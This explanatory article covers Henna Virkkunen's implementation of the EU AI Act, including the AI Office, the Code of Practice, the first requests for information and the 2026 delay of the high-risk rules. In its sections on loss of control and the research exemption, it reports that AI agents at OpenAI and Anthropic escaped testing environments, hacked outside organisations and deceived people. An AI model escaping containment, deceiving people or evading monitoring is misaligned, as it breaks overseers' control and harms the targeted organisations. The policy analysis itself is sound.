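# Henna Virkkunen on implementing and simplifying the EU AI Act

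## Henna Virkkunen's office and the law she applies

Henna Virkkunen (born 1972) is a Finnish politician who has been the European Commission's Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy since 1 December 2024. The Commission is the European Union's executive, which proposes EU laws and enforces some of them. Virkkunen is responsible for the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets duties for AI systems and models according to their risk. She is also responsible for the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose AI models. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform a wide range of tasks, and companies build them into many products.

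Her choices matter for AI safety because the EU's rules for such models are binding and the people who apply them work under her. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission's list of dangers, quoted by Fortune (2026), includes biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence and loss of control. In autumn 2026 Virkkunen publicly cited AI agents that had escaped their environment, inserted malicious code and deceived people, according to a Politico report summarised by Uuk in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). Such dangers did not come up when Parliament questioned her for the job two years earlier.

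### Ten years in the European Parliament

Virkkunen, a former journalist, served in Finnish governments from 2008 to 2014, first as minister of education, then as minister of public administration and local government, and for a few months also as minister of transport. She moved to the European Parliament in 2014 and worked mainly in its industry and research committee (ITRE).

Virkkunen's digital record in Parliament is solid, but most of it is not about AI. Kroet (2024), in *What were tech commissioner-designate Virkkunen’s policy concerns as an MEP?*, reviewed the 76 written questions Virkkunen submitted to the Commission between 2019 and 2024. About 15 dealt with technology and industry, including six on copyright and the audiovisual sector, and none that Kroet describes was about AI. Virkkunen drafted Parliament's reports on online platforms and on the cybersecurity of the EU's own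 institutions. Parltrack's *Henna Virkkunen* lists her as shadow rapporteur, the member who follows a file for a political group, for the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products. She also sat on AIDA, Parliament's special committee on artificial intelligence, according to Agence Europe's *Finland’s Henna Virkkunen appointed European Commissioner for Technological Sovereignty*.

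Virkkunen wrote ITRE's opinion on the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on the duties of online platforms and search engines. Another committee led the work on the law, with the Danish Social Democrat Christel Schaldemose as rapporteur. Virkkunen also took part in the negotiations, as Schaldemose later recalled.

Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, not Virkkunen, steered the AI Act through Parliament, and her clearest recorded position on it is her vote. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2024) for 13 March 2024 lists her among the 523 members in favour, with 46 against and 49 abstaining. One can't read much into that, because her group, the centre-right European People's Party, voted 153 to 1 in favour with four abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. A question she put to the Commission the previous November, on telecoms, is probably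 a better guide to her instincts. In it she called for ambitious numerical targets for cutting unnecessary regulation and for someone to monitor them, as Kroet noted. She also wanted rules to be consistent and predictable.

### The hearing of 12 November 2024

Parliament questions every proposed commissioner before it votes on the Commission as a whole. ITRE and the internal market committee questioned Virkkunen for a little over three hours, a week after Donald Trump's re-election. The verbatim record, the European Parliament's *Confirmation hearing of Henna Virkkunen* (2024), is the best source for the commitments she made.

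Virkkunen promised to have the AI Act "swiftly implemented as an enabler for innovation, in a transparent and predictable way". The European Parliament's press summary, *Hearing of Executive Vice-President-designate Henna Virkkunen* (2024), lists swift implementation among her commitments. A year later, however, the Commission proposed to postpone parts of the Act. She also wanted Europe to become an "AI continent" through access to supercomputers for start-ups within her first 100 days, a strategy for AI use in industry and public services, and a law to expand cloud computing.

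Members spent more of the evening on cutting burdens than on AI safety, and this was where they found Virkkunen vague. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who had abstained on the AI Act in March, asked which rules Virkkunen would cut, how she would measure the cuts and whether she would accept a rule of "one in, two out". Virkkunen answered that on her first day she would ask her staff to list every reporting obligation in EU digital law, and that after a year she would bring Parliament a "fitness check", a review of how the digital rules work together. Hahn called this very helpful and asked again about "one in, two out", but Virkkunen did not address it either time. Hahn spoke of cuts of 25% to 35%, while Virkkunen spoke of 20%, and more than 30% for small firms.

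When the Swedish conservative Arba Kokalari pressed her on overlapping laws, Virkkunen named telecoms and cybersecurity as the first two fields where she saw room to simplify. She did not include the AI Act, but she said that many digital laws would come up for review and asked whether some were too detailed. She also defended regulation to a sceptic, the Polish conservative Piotr Müller, arguing that companies making very large investments need legal certainty.

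Member after member asked whether Virkkunen would confront the new US administration over the big American platforms and stand firm on fines. Hanna Gedin of the Left asked for a guarantee that the DSA would hold whatever the pressure from Washington. Virkkunen replied in one sentence that everyone who does business in Europe has to respect its rules, and that she would fully enforce the DSA and its sister law on digital markets. Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen wants to boost European investment* judged that she had "skilfully sidestepped" several of these questions and had offered an overall vision more than a detailed agenda. That seems right, although she committed plainly to enforcement and repeated the commitment all evening. She avoided the hard case of X, the platform of Trump's ally Elon Musk. Members kept asking about it, but she never named it, though she spoke of Commission action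 on Temu, AliExpress, YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok.

Virkkunen used the term "general-purpose AI models" once in her answers, in a reply about copyright. When the Irish liberal Michael McNamara asked how she would make sure that the AI Office enforced the Act transparently, she described banned practices and high-risk uses. Neither she nor her questioners raised loss of control or the misuse of very capable models.

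Parliament then postponed its decisions on her and the other vice-presidents heard that day, while the political groups negotiated. On 20 November the groups' coordinators, representing at least two thirds of committee members, found her qualified, as the committee chairs Budka and Cavazzini (2024) reported.

### What the AI Act requires

The part of the Act that Virkkunen described to Parliament sorts AI systems by how they are used. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four risk levels.

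The top tier consists of practices that the Act bans outright. The Act originally banned eight, including social scoring, manipulation that causes harm, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. A ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, takes effect in December 2026.

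High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must meet certain requirements to sell them. A system can be high-risk because it serves a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety part of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device (Annex I). In both cases, the provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, design the system so that a human can oversee it, and assess whether it meets these requirements before selling it.

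The next level down carries transparency duties. A chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and whoever publishes a deepfake must disclose it. Most other AI, such as spam filters, carries no new duties of this kind.

General-purpose models fit badly into such a scheme, since nobody can list in advance what people will use them for. The Act therefore gives them separate rules, which attach to the model itself. Every provider has to document its model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data, with some relief for open-source models. The most capable models carry further duties because of "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that they could cause. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single arithmetic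 steps), and the Commission can designate other models too. Providers in this class have to:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- secure the model against theft and tampering.

They can show that they do so by following a voluntary Code of Practice from 2025.

Both sets of rules can apply to one product. If a start-up builds a recruitment tool on Claude, Anthropic must fulfil the duties for the model and the start-up must fulfil those for a high-risk system.

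The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties were to arrive in stages:

| Original date | What was to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models; deadline for member states to name their authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | High-risk systems under Annex III; transparency duties; the Commission's power to enforce the rules for models |
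| 2 August 2027 | High-risk systems under Annex I; general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |

Virkkunen inherited this calendar when she took office, two months before its first date. Model providers had duties for a full year before the Commission could punish violations. The high-risk dates were workable only if technical standards were ready in time, which the Commission did not control. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, pushed the high-risk dates back.

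### Who decides what

Only the Commission can propose an EU law of this kind. Parliament and the Council, where the ministers of the 27 member states sit, then amend the proposal and adopt or reject it. Once the law is in force, the Commission supervises general-purpose models through the AI Office. National authorities supervise most AI systems, so a complaint about a hiring tool in Spain goes to a Spanish authority. European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, write the harmonised standards that turn phrases like "appropriate human oversight" into requirements an engineer can test. A company that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the law.

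At the hearing, Virkkunen repeated Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's line that the whole College of commissioners takes all decisions together. Proposals to amend the AI Act and fines on model providers are legally the Commission's. Von der Leyen also sets each commissioner's tasks in a mission letter. Virkkunen's letter already included the cloud and AI law she promised Parliament, an idea that came from Mario Draghi's report on competitiveness, as Agence Europe noted. Other commissioners also have a say: Stéphane Séjourné on industry, Ekaterina Zaharieva on research and start-ups, and Michael McGrath on consumer protection.

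Virkkunen can fairly be held responsible for her promises and public arguments, the priorities she gives the departments under her, the drafts she brings to the College, and the positions she takes when she speaks for the Commission in talks with Parliament and governments. She shares responsibility for a proposal once the College adopts it, and is much less responsible for the final text, because Parliament and the Council can rewrite it. Late standards are mostly other people's fault, though she is partly responsible for how the Commission responds to the delay.

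### The AI Office

Virkkunen's most direct responsibility is for the AI Office. It belongs to DG CONNECT, the Commission's directorate-general for digital policy, which reports to her. According to the European Commission, the office can evaluate general-purpose models, demand information and corrective measures from their providers, and impose sanctions. It also supports national authorities. Its powers to compel providers took effect in August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

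The AI Office both promotes European AI and polices the companies that make it, under a commissioner who also has both tasks. Data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* lists six units: one for regulation and compliance, one for AI safety, and four for robotics and research excellence, innovation and policy coordination, AI for societal good, and health. Combining these tasks has a practical advantage, because engineers who know the industry work close to the people who write guidance for it. It also makes the total headcount a poor guide to how many people examine dangerous models.

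The Commission planned in May 2024 for the AI Office to have 140 staff (Eunews, 2024). At her hearing that November, Virkkunen said it had 70 and expected 130 in the following year. By mid-2026, about two years after the plan, it had more than 140, according to her written reply to Piotr Müller, which Pisonero Hernández covered in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Over 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Müller had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules, after revelations about Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people at the end of July. The two counts may cover different groups of staff, but by either count roughly forty people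 work on the most technically demanding part of the law.

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office also had trouble filling senior posts, including head of the safety unit. At the time, the office had some 125 staff and, by the article's count, well over 100 responsibilities. The article also found that the safety unit had attracted strong researchers, including Jan Brauner from Oxford and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute. Uuk noted that by October 2026 the Commission faced criticism at home over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. For comparison, Virkkunen had told Parliament in 2024 that the team enforcing the DSA would grow from about 100 people to 200 by the end of 2025.

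## Guidance, the Code of Practice and the first enforcement steps

The Commission published guidelines on the AI Act's banned practices on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect. It published a second set, on what counts as an AI system, on 6 February. Neither set is binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but companies can learn from them what the Commission would object to.

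The guidelines explain the bans mostly through examples. A call centre may not use webcams and voice analysis to track anger in its employees, since the Act bans emotion recognition at work, but the ban doesn't stop it from tracking anger in its customers. The ban covers only biometric data such as faces and voices, so it doesn't apply to software that guesses a worker's mood from the wording of an email. For the definition of an AI system, the Commission's main test is whether the software infers from its input how to produce an output. This excludes simple statistics and older chess programs that search through moves using rules people wrote.

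All this helped employers and software firms more than it helped people worried about the most capable models. The Code of Practice was the important document for those models.

### The Code of Practice

Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the Code, and more than 1,000 companies, researchers, rights holders and civil society groups commented on the drafts. The work began in September 2024, before Virkkunen took office. The Act's deadline was 2 May 2025, but the final text came out on 10 July, 23 days before the duties for new models applied.

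The Code has three chapters. Under the transparency chapter, a provider fills in a standard form with details about its model, such as its design, training data and energy use, and keeps it up to date. Under the copyright chapter, a provider's web crawlers must obey robots.txt, the file that lists which parts of a website crawlers should not access. The provider must also avoid known piracy sites, take steps against outputs that infringe copyright, and name a contact for complaints. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) noted that the provider must also publish which crawlers it uses.

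The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Such a company writes down in advance how much risk it will accept and what it will do when a model comes close to that level. It must always examine four dangers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation;
- loss of control.

The company tests the model, normally with outside evaluators as well as its own staff, and sends the AI Office a report around the time of release. It also reports serious incidents within fixed periods. The period is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems.

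Signing the Code is voluntary, but the legal duties behind it are mandatory. The Commission mainly checks whether a signatory follows the Code. A company that does not sign must prove in another way that it meets the same duties, and can expect more questions. When the Code came out, Virkkunen invited every provider to sign and called it a clear, collaborative route to compliance.

Most of the large developers signed the Code of Practice. By early August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules an over-reach. Meta refused to sign. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer had signed by then.

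Kaplan's complaint has some basis, because the Code is much more specific than the law. For instance, the Act requires only "a policy" on copyright and does not mention piracy sites. But a code is meant to turn short legal phrases into concrete steps, and Meta was free to comply with the Act in another way.

Rights holders had the opposite complaint. In July 2025, about forty organisations from publishing, music, film and other creative fields protested that the Code and its related documents failed to protect their members' work. According to the Code, following its copyright chapter does not amount to complying with copyright law, so a publisher can still sue, but that is of little use if the publisher cannot find out whether a company trained on its books.

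Safety advocates worried that if a safety report arrives around the time of a model's release, officials can hardly use it to stop a dangerous model. They also worried about proof, since companies write these reports about themselves. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the think tanks The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain raised this problem in an open letter in November 2026. They argued that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, such as claims about computing power and evaluation results, and that the EU needs its own capacity to verify them. The difficulty of verification seems to be the most serious objection, since a regulator that can't check a test result has to take the company's word for it.

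Another weak point came up when the AI Office met the signatories in July 2026. Some companies have "marginal-risk" clauses, under which they could consider releasing an unsafe model if competitors had begun to do so. Uuk reported that the AI Office told them they could invoke such a clause only in exceptional circumstances, with evidence and procedural safeguards. That is stricter than leaving the decision to the company, but a lab could still use a competitor's recklessness to justify releasing an unsafe model.

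### A year of duties without fines

In July 2025 the Commission also published guidelines on who counts as a provider of a general-purpose model. As a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. The threshold for systemic risk is 100 times higher. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Virkkunen presented the guidelines as a source of legal certainty for both start-ups and large developers.

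The second was the template for the public summary of training data. A provider names the large public datasets it used, lists the web domains from which it collected the most content (with a lighter rule for small firms), and describes the rest in general terms. A newspaper has a fair chance of finding its website on the list, but a novelist can't use the summary to check whether a particular book is in the data.

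Virkkunen told Piotr Müller, in a reply covered by Pisonero Hernández, that requests for information and access to models would only "become mandatory" in August 2026. Until then the AI Office could only ask, and asking achieved little on training data. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reports that many developers published thin summaries or none at all. The results on safety are harder to judge from outside because the exchanges were confidential. Virkkunen described a very close dialogue with some providers in the months before enforcement began.

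### The first requests for information

When its powers took effect on 2 August 2026, the AI Office opened one channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another for firms that build on a model and want to report its provider. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes both. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which came into force on 10 August, sets out the procedure for using the new powers: how a provider must open its model to evaluators, how the Commission picks independent experts, and how a company can defend itself before it is fined.

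The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August, and Virkkunen explained them to Euractiv that week. Some developers of the most advanced models, which she did not name, had to say how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Some providers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been talking closely to them. The Commission separately sent questions about copyright to more than 30 developers that had not published the training-data summary or had not answered informal inquiries.

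A Reuters interview of 9 October, carried in Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), differs from Euractiv's account. It reports that the safety questions went to more than 30 companies, that the copyright questions came later, and that fines could reach 7% of turnover. Euractiv's account is probably right. It fits what Virkkunen told the Commission's scientific advisers, also on 9 October, and 7% is the Act's ceiling for banned practices, not for breaches of the model rules. The Reuters interview adds that Chinese companies received requests too.

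If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and can fine the company if it fails to answer the second. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on AI models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A hypothetical company with a turnover of €4 billion that never carried out the risk assessment the law requires could be fined at most €120 million, or 3% of its turnover. If its turnover were €400 million, 3% would be only €12 million, so the ceiling would be €15 million instead. The actual fine could be far lower, because the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and may take the company's commitments under the Code into account. A developer with billions in revenue might well fear losing access to the European market more than the fine.

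### Virkkunen on loss of control

By 2026 Virkkunen was talking regularly about loss of control, which had not come up at her hearing. In April she said the Act covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, "mainly" through its rules on general-purpose AI (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*). The AI Office was then still assessing the new risks.

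In early July, presenting a plan on AI and cybersecurity, Virkkunen said that advanced AI can find ways to exploit software flaws in minutes or hours, at a fraction of the cost of human experts. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, she said that developers must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market, and that testing before release is "key to reducing risk". She also announced a call to expand the EU's own evaluation capacity, which she wanted running by 2027.

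Virkkunen gave her clearest warning on 25 August 2026, after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic had become public. She told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that the EU regards humans losing control of AI as one of the most serious security risks. She added, "I wouldn't say I'm afraid of it", but wanted companies and authorities to keep assessing models after they enter the market (The Express Tribune, *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*, 2026). The day before, she had said that hostile actors were ready to exploit AI and that the Act provides safeguards against them (Borak, *EU seeks to get ahead of AI risks with regulation, Virkkunen says*, 2026).

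On 9 October Virkkunen went further, telling Reuters that EU rules can deal with rogue AI systems because they cover a model's entire life. Some technology companies had called the Act outdated, but she said lawmakers had anticipated new developments by requiring risk assessments, outside experts and continued monitoring, Dunya News reported.

She also met the AI Act's Scientific Panel that day. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's 60 independent experts on 1 June. Most are academics, and the chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Four members, including Bengio, had helped lead the drafting of the Code. The panel advises on how to evaluate and classify models and can issue alerts about them. If a simple majority of members approves an alert, the Commission can demand information, run an evaluation or classify the model as one with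 systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

According to the European Commission, the special meeting on 9 October covered models that had escaped control, whether humans can still monitor how models work, and AI that improves itself. Virkkunen said in her opening remarks that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, and that one question was whether these models run in environments they cannot break out of. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the remarks.

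Five days later, in Dublin, Virkkunen said AI companies must keep control of their systems even though relentless competition pushes them to relax their efforts, Cyprus News Agency's *Η ΕΕ εκφράζει ανησυχία για έναν αγώνα δρόμου στον τομέα της ΤΝ* (2026) reported. She also said hacking incidents and so-called rogue AI undermine trust in the technology, according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026). In November, while pressing for an international agreement, she warned that such incidents were likely to happen again, Uuk noted.

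Over these months Virkkunen came to treat loss of control as a present problem. She thinks the Act is strict enough to deal with it and that the remaining work is to apply it.

### The research exemption

In summer 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and hacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The Act is difficult to apply to this case because the agents escaped during tests, even though the Commission's list of systemic risks includes both loss of control and cyber offence.

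The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before its provider places it on the market. Lawmakers did not want scientists and start-ups to have to follow product rules in the laboratory. Constantin reported that lawyers conclude this exemption puts the two companies' testing out of the Commission's reach. According to Uuk, The New York Times also found that the Hugging Face breach fell into a murky area for enforcement. The Commission was probably not surprised, since consultations in 2025 had already shown that companies wanted guidance on what the exemption covers.

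The contrary argument rests on the company's duties. A provider with a systemic-risk model on the European market must assess and reduce risks that may stem from the model's development as well as its sale and use. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's life begins with its main training run, long before release. On this reading, the Commission can ask whether the company's risk assessment was good enough, given that its agents got out, without regulating the test itself. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

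Virkkunen's July remark about evaluating models before release helps this case only a little. A company could accept that it must finish its evaluations before it sells a model and still argue that the law lets it run them as it likes. The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions", but this phrase refers to planned trials outside the laboratory and would be hard to apply to an unintended escape.

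Whether the exemption applies probably depends largely on which models escaped. It looks weak if a company was already selling the model, or a close relative of it, in Europe. For an unreleased model, the lawyers' reading is at least as good as the Commission's. According to Euractiv, OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act, so it evidently thought the Act might apply, although a cautious company might report an incident without conceding that it does.

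Virkkunen's claim of 9 October is only partly convincing. The rules identify the right danger and give the Commission strong powers over models on the market, but it is uncertain whether they apply in the laboratory, where these agents escaped.

Her critics are more concerned with speed. Axel Voss, a German MEP from her own political group, said after the incidents that the Commission's working methods don't suit such a fast-moving field and that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, Uuk reported. He also complained that the Commission had neglected the question of who pays for damage caused by AI. Voss has a point about pace, since OpenAI disclosed its breach in July and the AI Office sent formal requests in October, according to Stanciuc, after finding the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient. In the Commission's defence, it had no power to compel anyone until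 August, and the unit that examines such cases has only about forty people.

In the autumn, the AI Office, with help from the Scientific Panel, asked both companies more pointed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, it asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. Uuk noted that the Commission also wanted to know about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The question about risk assessment suggests that the AI Office is building its case on the companies' duties, which would let it avoid a direct dispute over the exemption.

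On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stanciuc, they could open that month or be delayed until January. Some media had reported investigations since October, but a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. If the Commission opens proceedings and moves towards a fine, it will have to explain in its preliminary findings how it interprets the exemption. The companies could respond in writing and later challenge a fine before the Court of Justice.

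## Delaying and amending the AI Act

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule, but those for high-risk systems did not. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules, a year after Virkkunen had promised Parliament swift implementation and two months after she had spoken against a delay.

### Paris and the liability directive

At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, Virkkunen said she agreed with industry that Europe had too many overlapping rules. She promised to cut red tape and to apply the AI Act in a way that favours innovation. The Act's first bans had taken effect just over a week earlier, and she did not yet propose changing any of its dates.

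During the summit the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, a 2022 proposal on compensation for harm caused by AI. A person who sues over such harm normally has to prove that someone was at fault and that the fault caused the damage, but the company holds the evidence. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If the claimant showed that the company had breached a duty of care and that the breach had probably influenced the system's output, the court would have presumed the causal link unless the company disproved it.

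The Commission's official reason for withdrawing the proposed directive was that it saw no prospect of agreement on the text. Virkkunen told the Financial Times that the aim was to make Europe more competitive, and denied that the Commission was giving in to American pressure. In April she told MEPs that a directive would have produced different rules in different countries, and that the EU should enforce the laws it had before adding new ones. Axel Voss, who was steering the proposal through Parliament, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake, and consumer groups also wanted to keep the directive.

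Virkkunen's point about different national rules is weak, because without the directive each country keeps its own fault rules. She had a better argument in the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. It covers software and doesn't require injured people to prove fault. But it compensates only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would help someone hurt by a faulty lift but not a job applicant unfairly rejected by a hiring tool.

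### "Stop the clock"

At a meeting of ministers in Luxembourg on 6 June 2025, Poland, which was chairing the Council, promoted the idea of postponing parts of the Act, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*. *EU's Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Czechia wanted a two-year delay, Germany was open to an extension and Spain warned against deregulation. Virkkunen said that standards and guidelines had to be in place before the rules took effect, and that she did not "rule out" postponing parts of the law.

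In early July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman answered that there would be no pause and no grace period, and the duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August. Governments kept up the pressure. Denmark had just taken over the Council presidency, and its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, told Euronews (2025) that there were "no sacred cows" in the EU's digital laws.

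On 23 September Virkkunen said she wanted to keep the AI Act's original timeline, with standards ready and national authorities in place. But Bertuzzi (2025) noted in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* that the Commission was already considering a "stop the clock" proposal for November or December. In her first progress report, published by the European Commission (2025) that autumn, Virkkunen announced "targeted adjustments" to the Act.

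By 12 November, Virkkunen had changed her position. According to *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty* (Kroet, 2025), she announced "targeted amendments" at the Web Summit in Lisbon and pointed to the missing standards. She gave legal certainty as a reason to amend the law, though before September she had warned that a delay could undermine it.

Virkkunen changed her position on the dates but kept the condition she had set in June, that standards must be ready before the rules apply. Her September statement may have been partly tactical, since conceding a delay would have given the standards bodies less reason to hurry. If so, the tactic hurt companies that believed her and prepared for August 2026.

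### Why the standards mattered

In 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the AI standards by April 2025. The two bodies missed that date, and their work continued into 2026.

Companies can legally comply without standards, but it is harder. Without a standard, the seller of a recruitment tool has to decide what counts as good enough data or human oversight, then defend that choice to an authority. Standards also affect the cost of certifying some products. Certain product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it also follows standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI requirements. Otherwise it has to pay an outside body to assess the product.

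National governments were late too, and in her progress report Virkkunen called their delays "a serious concern".

There was a good case for some delay, particularly for small firms, which can't easily pay lawyers to interpret phrases that engineers haven't yet defined. But the Commission was late as well. The Act required it to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk, and in May its press release *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) still called them "upcoming". The Commission could also have written common specifications, a legal substitute for late standards.

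### From proposal to law

The Commission presented the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. Its main proposal was to tie the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards. Once the Commission had confirmed that standards or other adequate support were available, companies would have had six months to comply for Annex III systems and twelve for Annex I systems. Without that confirmation, the rules would have started on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

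*EU simplification efforts now reach the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Bonini, 2025) reported that the Commission promised businesses savings of €5 billion. That figure was for the whole digital package, not only the AI Act. The package also contained a second proposal, mostly on data protection, which is still under negotiation.

Lawmakers separated the AI part from the rest and hurried it through so that it would take effect before 2 August 2026, the deadline it was meant to postpone. Parliament adopted amendments on 26 March 2026, and negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved the deal on 16 June, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).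 The law entered into force on 27 July.

The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), differs from the Commission's proposal on several points:

| Subject | Proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III systems | Six months after the Commission confirms that support is ready; 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
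| Annex I systems | Twelve months after the confirmation; 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| AI literacy of staff | A task for the Commission and member states, no longer a duty for companies | Companies must support it, but need not guarantee any level |
| Systems in a high-risk area that the provider considers harmless | No registration in the EU database | Registration with less information |
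| Firms slightly too big to count as small or medium-sized | Same relief as smaller firms | Same relief as smaller firms |
| AI Office | Sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own model, and of AI in the largest platforms and search engines | The same, with exceptions and detailed powers of investigation |
| Machine-readable marking of AI content, for generators already on sale | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
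| Machinery | Stays directly under the high-risk rules | Moves to the EU's machinery law |
| Sexual images without consent; child abuse material | No new ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |

Parliament and the Council mostly made the proposal stricter, with machinery as the main exception. They also removed a weakness by fixing the dates. Under the Commission's version, a company could not have known its deadline until six or twelve months before it, and every decision on whether to confirm readiness would have attracted lobbying. But the rules now start on the fixed dates even if the standards are still missing. Under the Regulation, the Commission is to have the supporting material ready "in due time", but that does not bind CEN and CENELEC.

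Under the original Act's literacy duty, a bank that gave its staff a chatbot, for example, had to ensure, as far as it could, that they understood the tool well enough. The Commission proposed dropping the duty. The final law requires the bank to take some step, such as offering a course, but the bank does not break the law merely because an employee learned little from it.

The relief for mid-sized firms applies to companies that have fewer than 750 employees and stay under certain financial limits. They can use simpler documentation and face lower fines. The maximum fine for most breaches of the high-risk rules was €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. For these firms, it is now whichever is lower, so a firm with a turnover of €100 million faces a maximum fine of €3 million instead of €15 million.

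The AI Office gained the most power. If OpenAI builds an assistant on its own model, the office now supervises the assistant as well as the model. It can inspect company premises, order access to systems and impose fines. National authorities still supervise some sensitive fields, including critical infrastructure, the courts and AI systems that police forces provide. The European Parliament and Council added a duty to give the office "adequate resources", but this is subject to the normal budget procedure, so it has no guaranteed money for the new work, which matters because its safety unit is so small.

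### A CV-screening tool and a lift

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants originally had to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026, because hiring is on the Annex III list. The new date is 2 December 2027, 16 months later. Until then, laws on discrimination and data protection still protect applicants, but the AI Act does not oblige the company to check its training data for bias or to design the tool so that a recruiter can oversee it.

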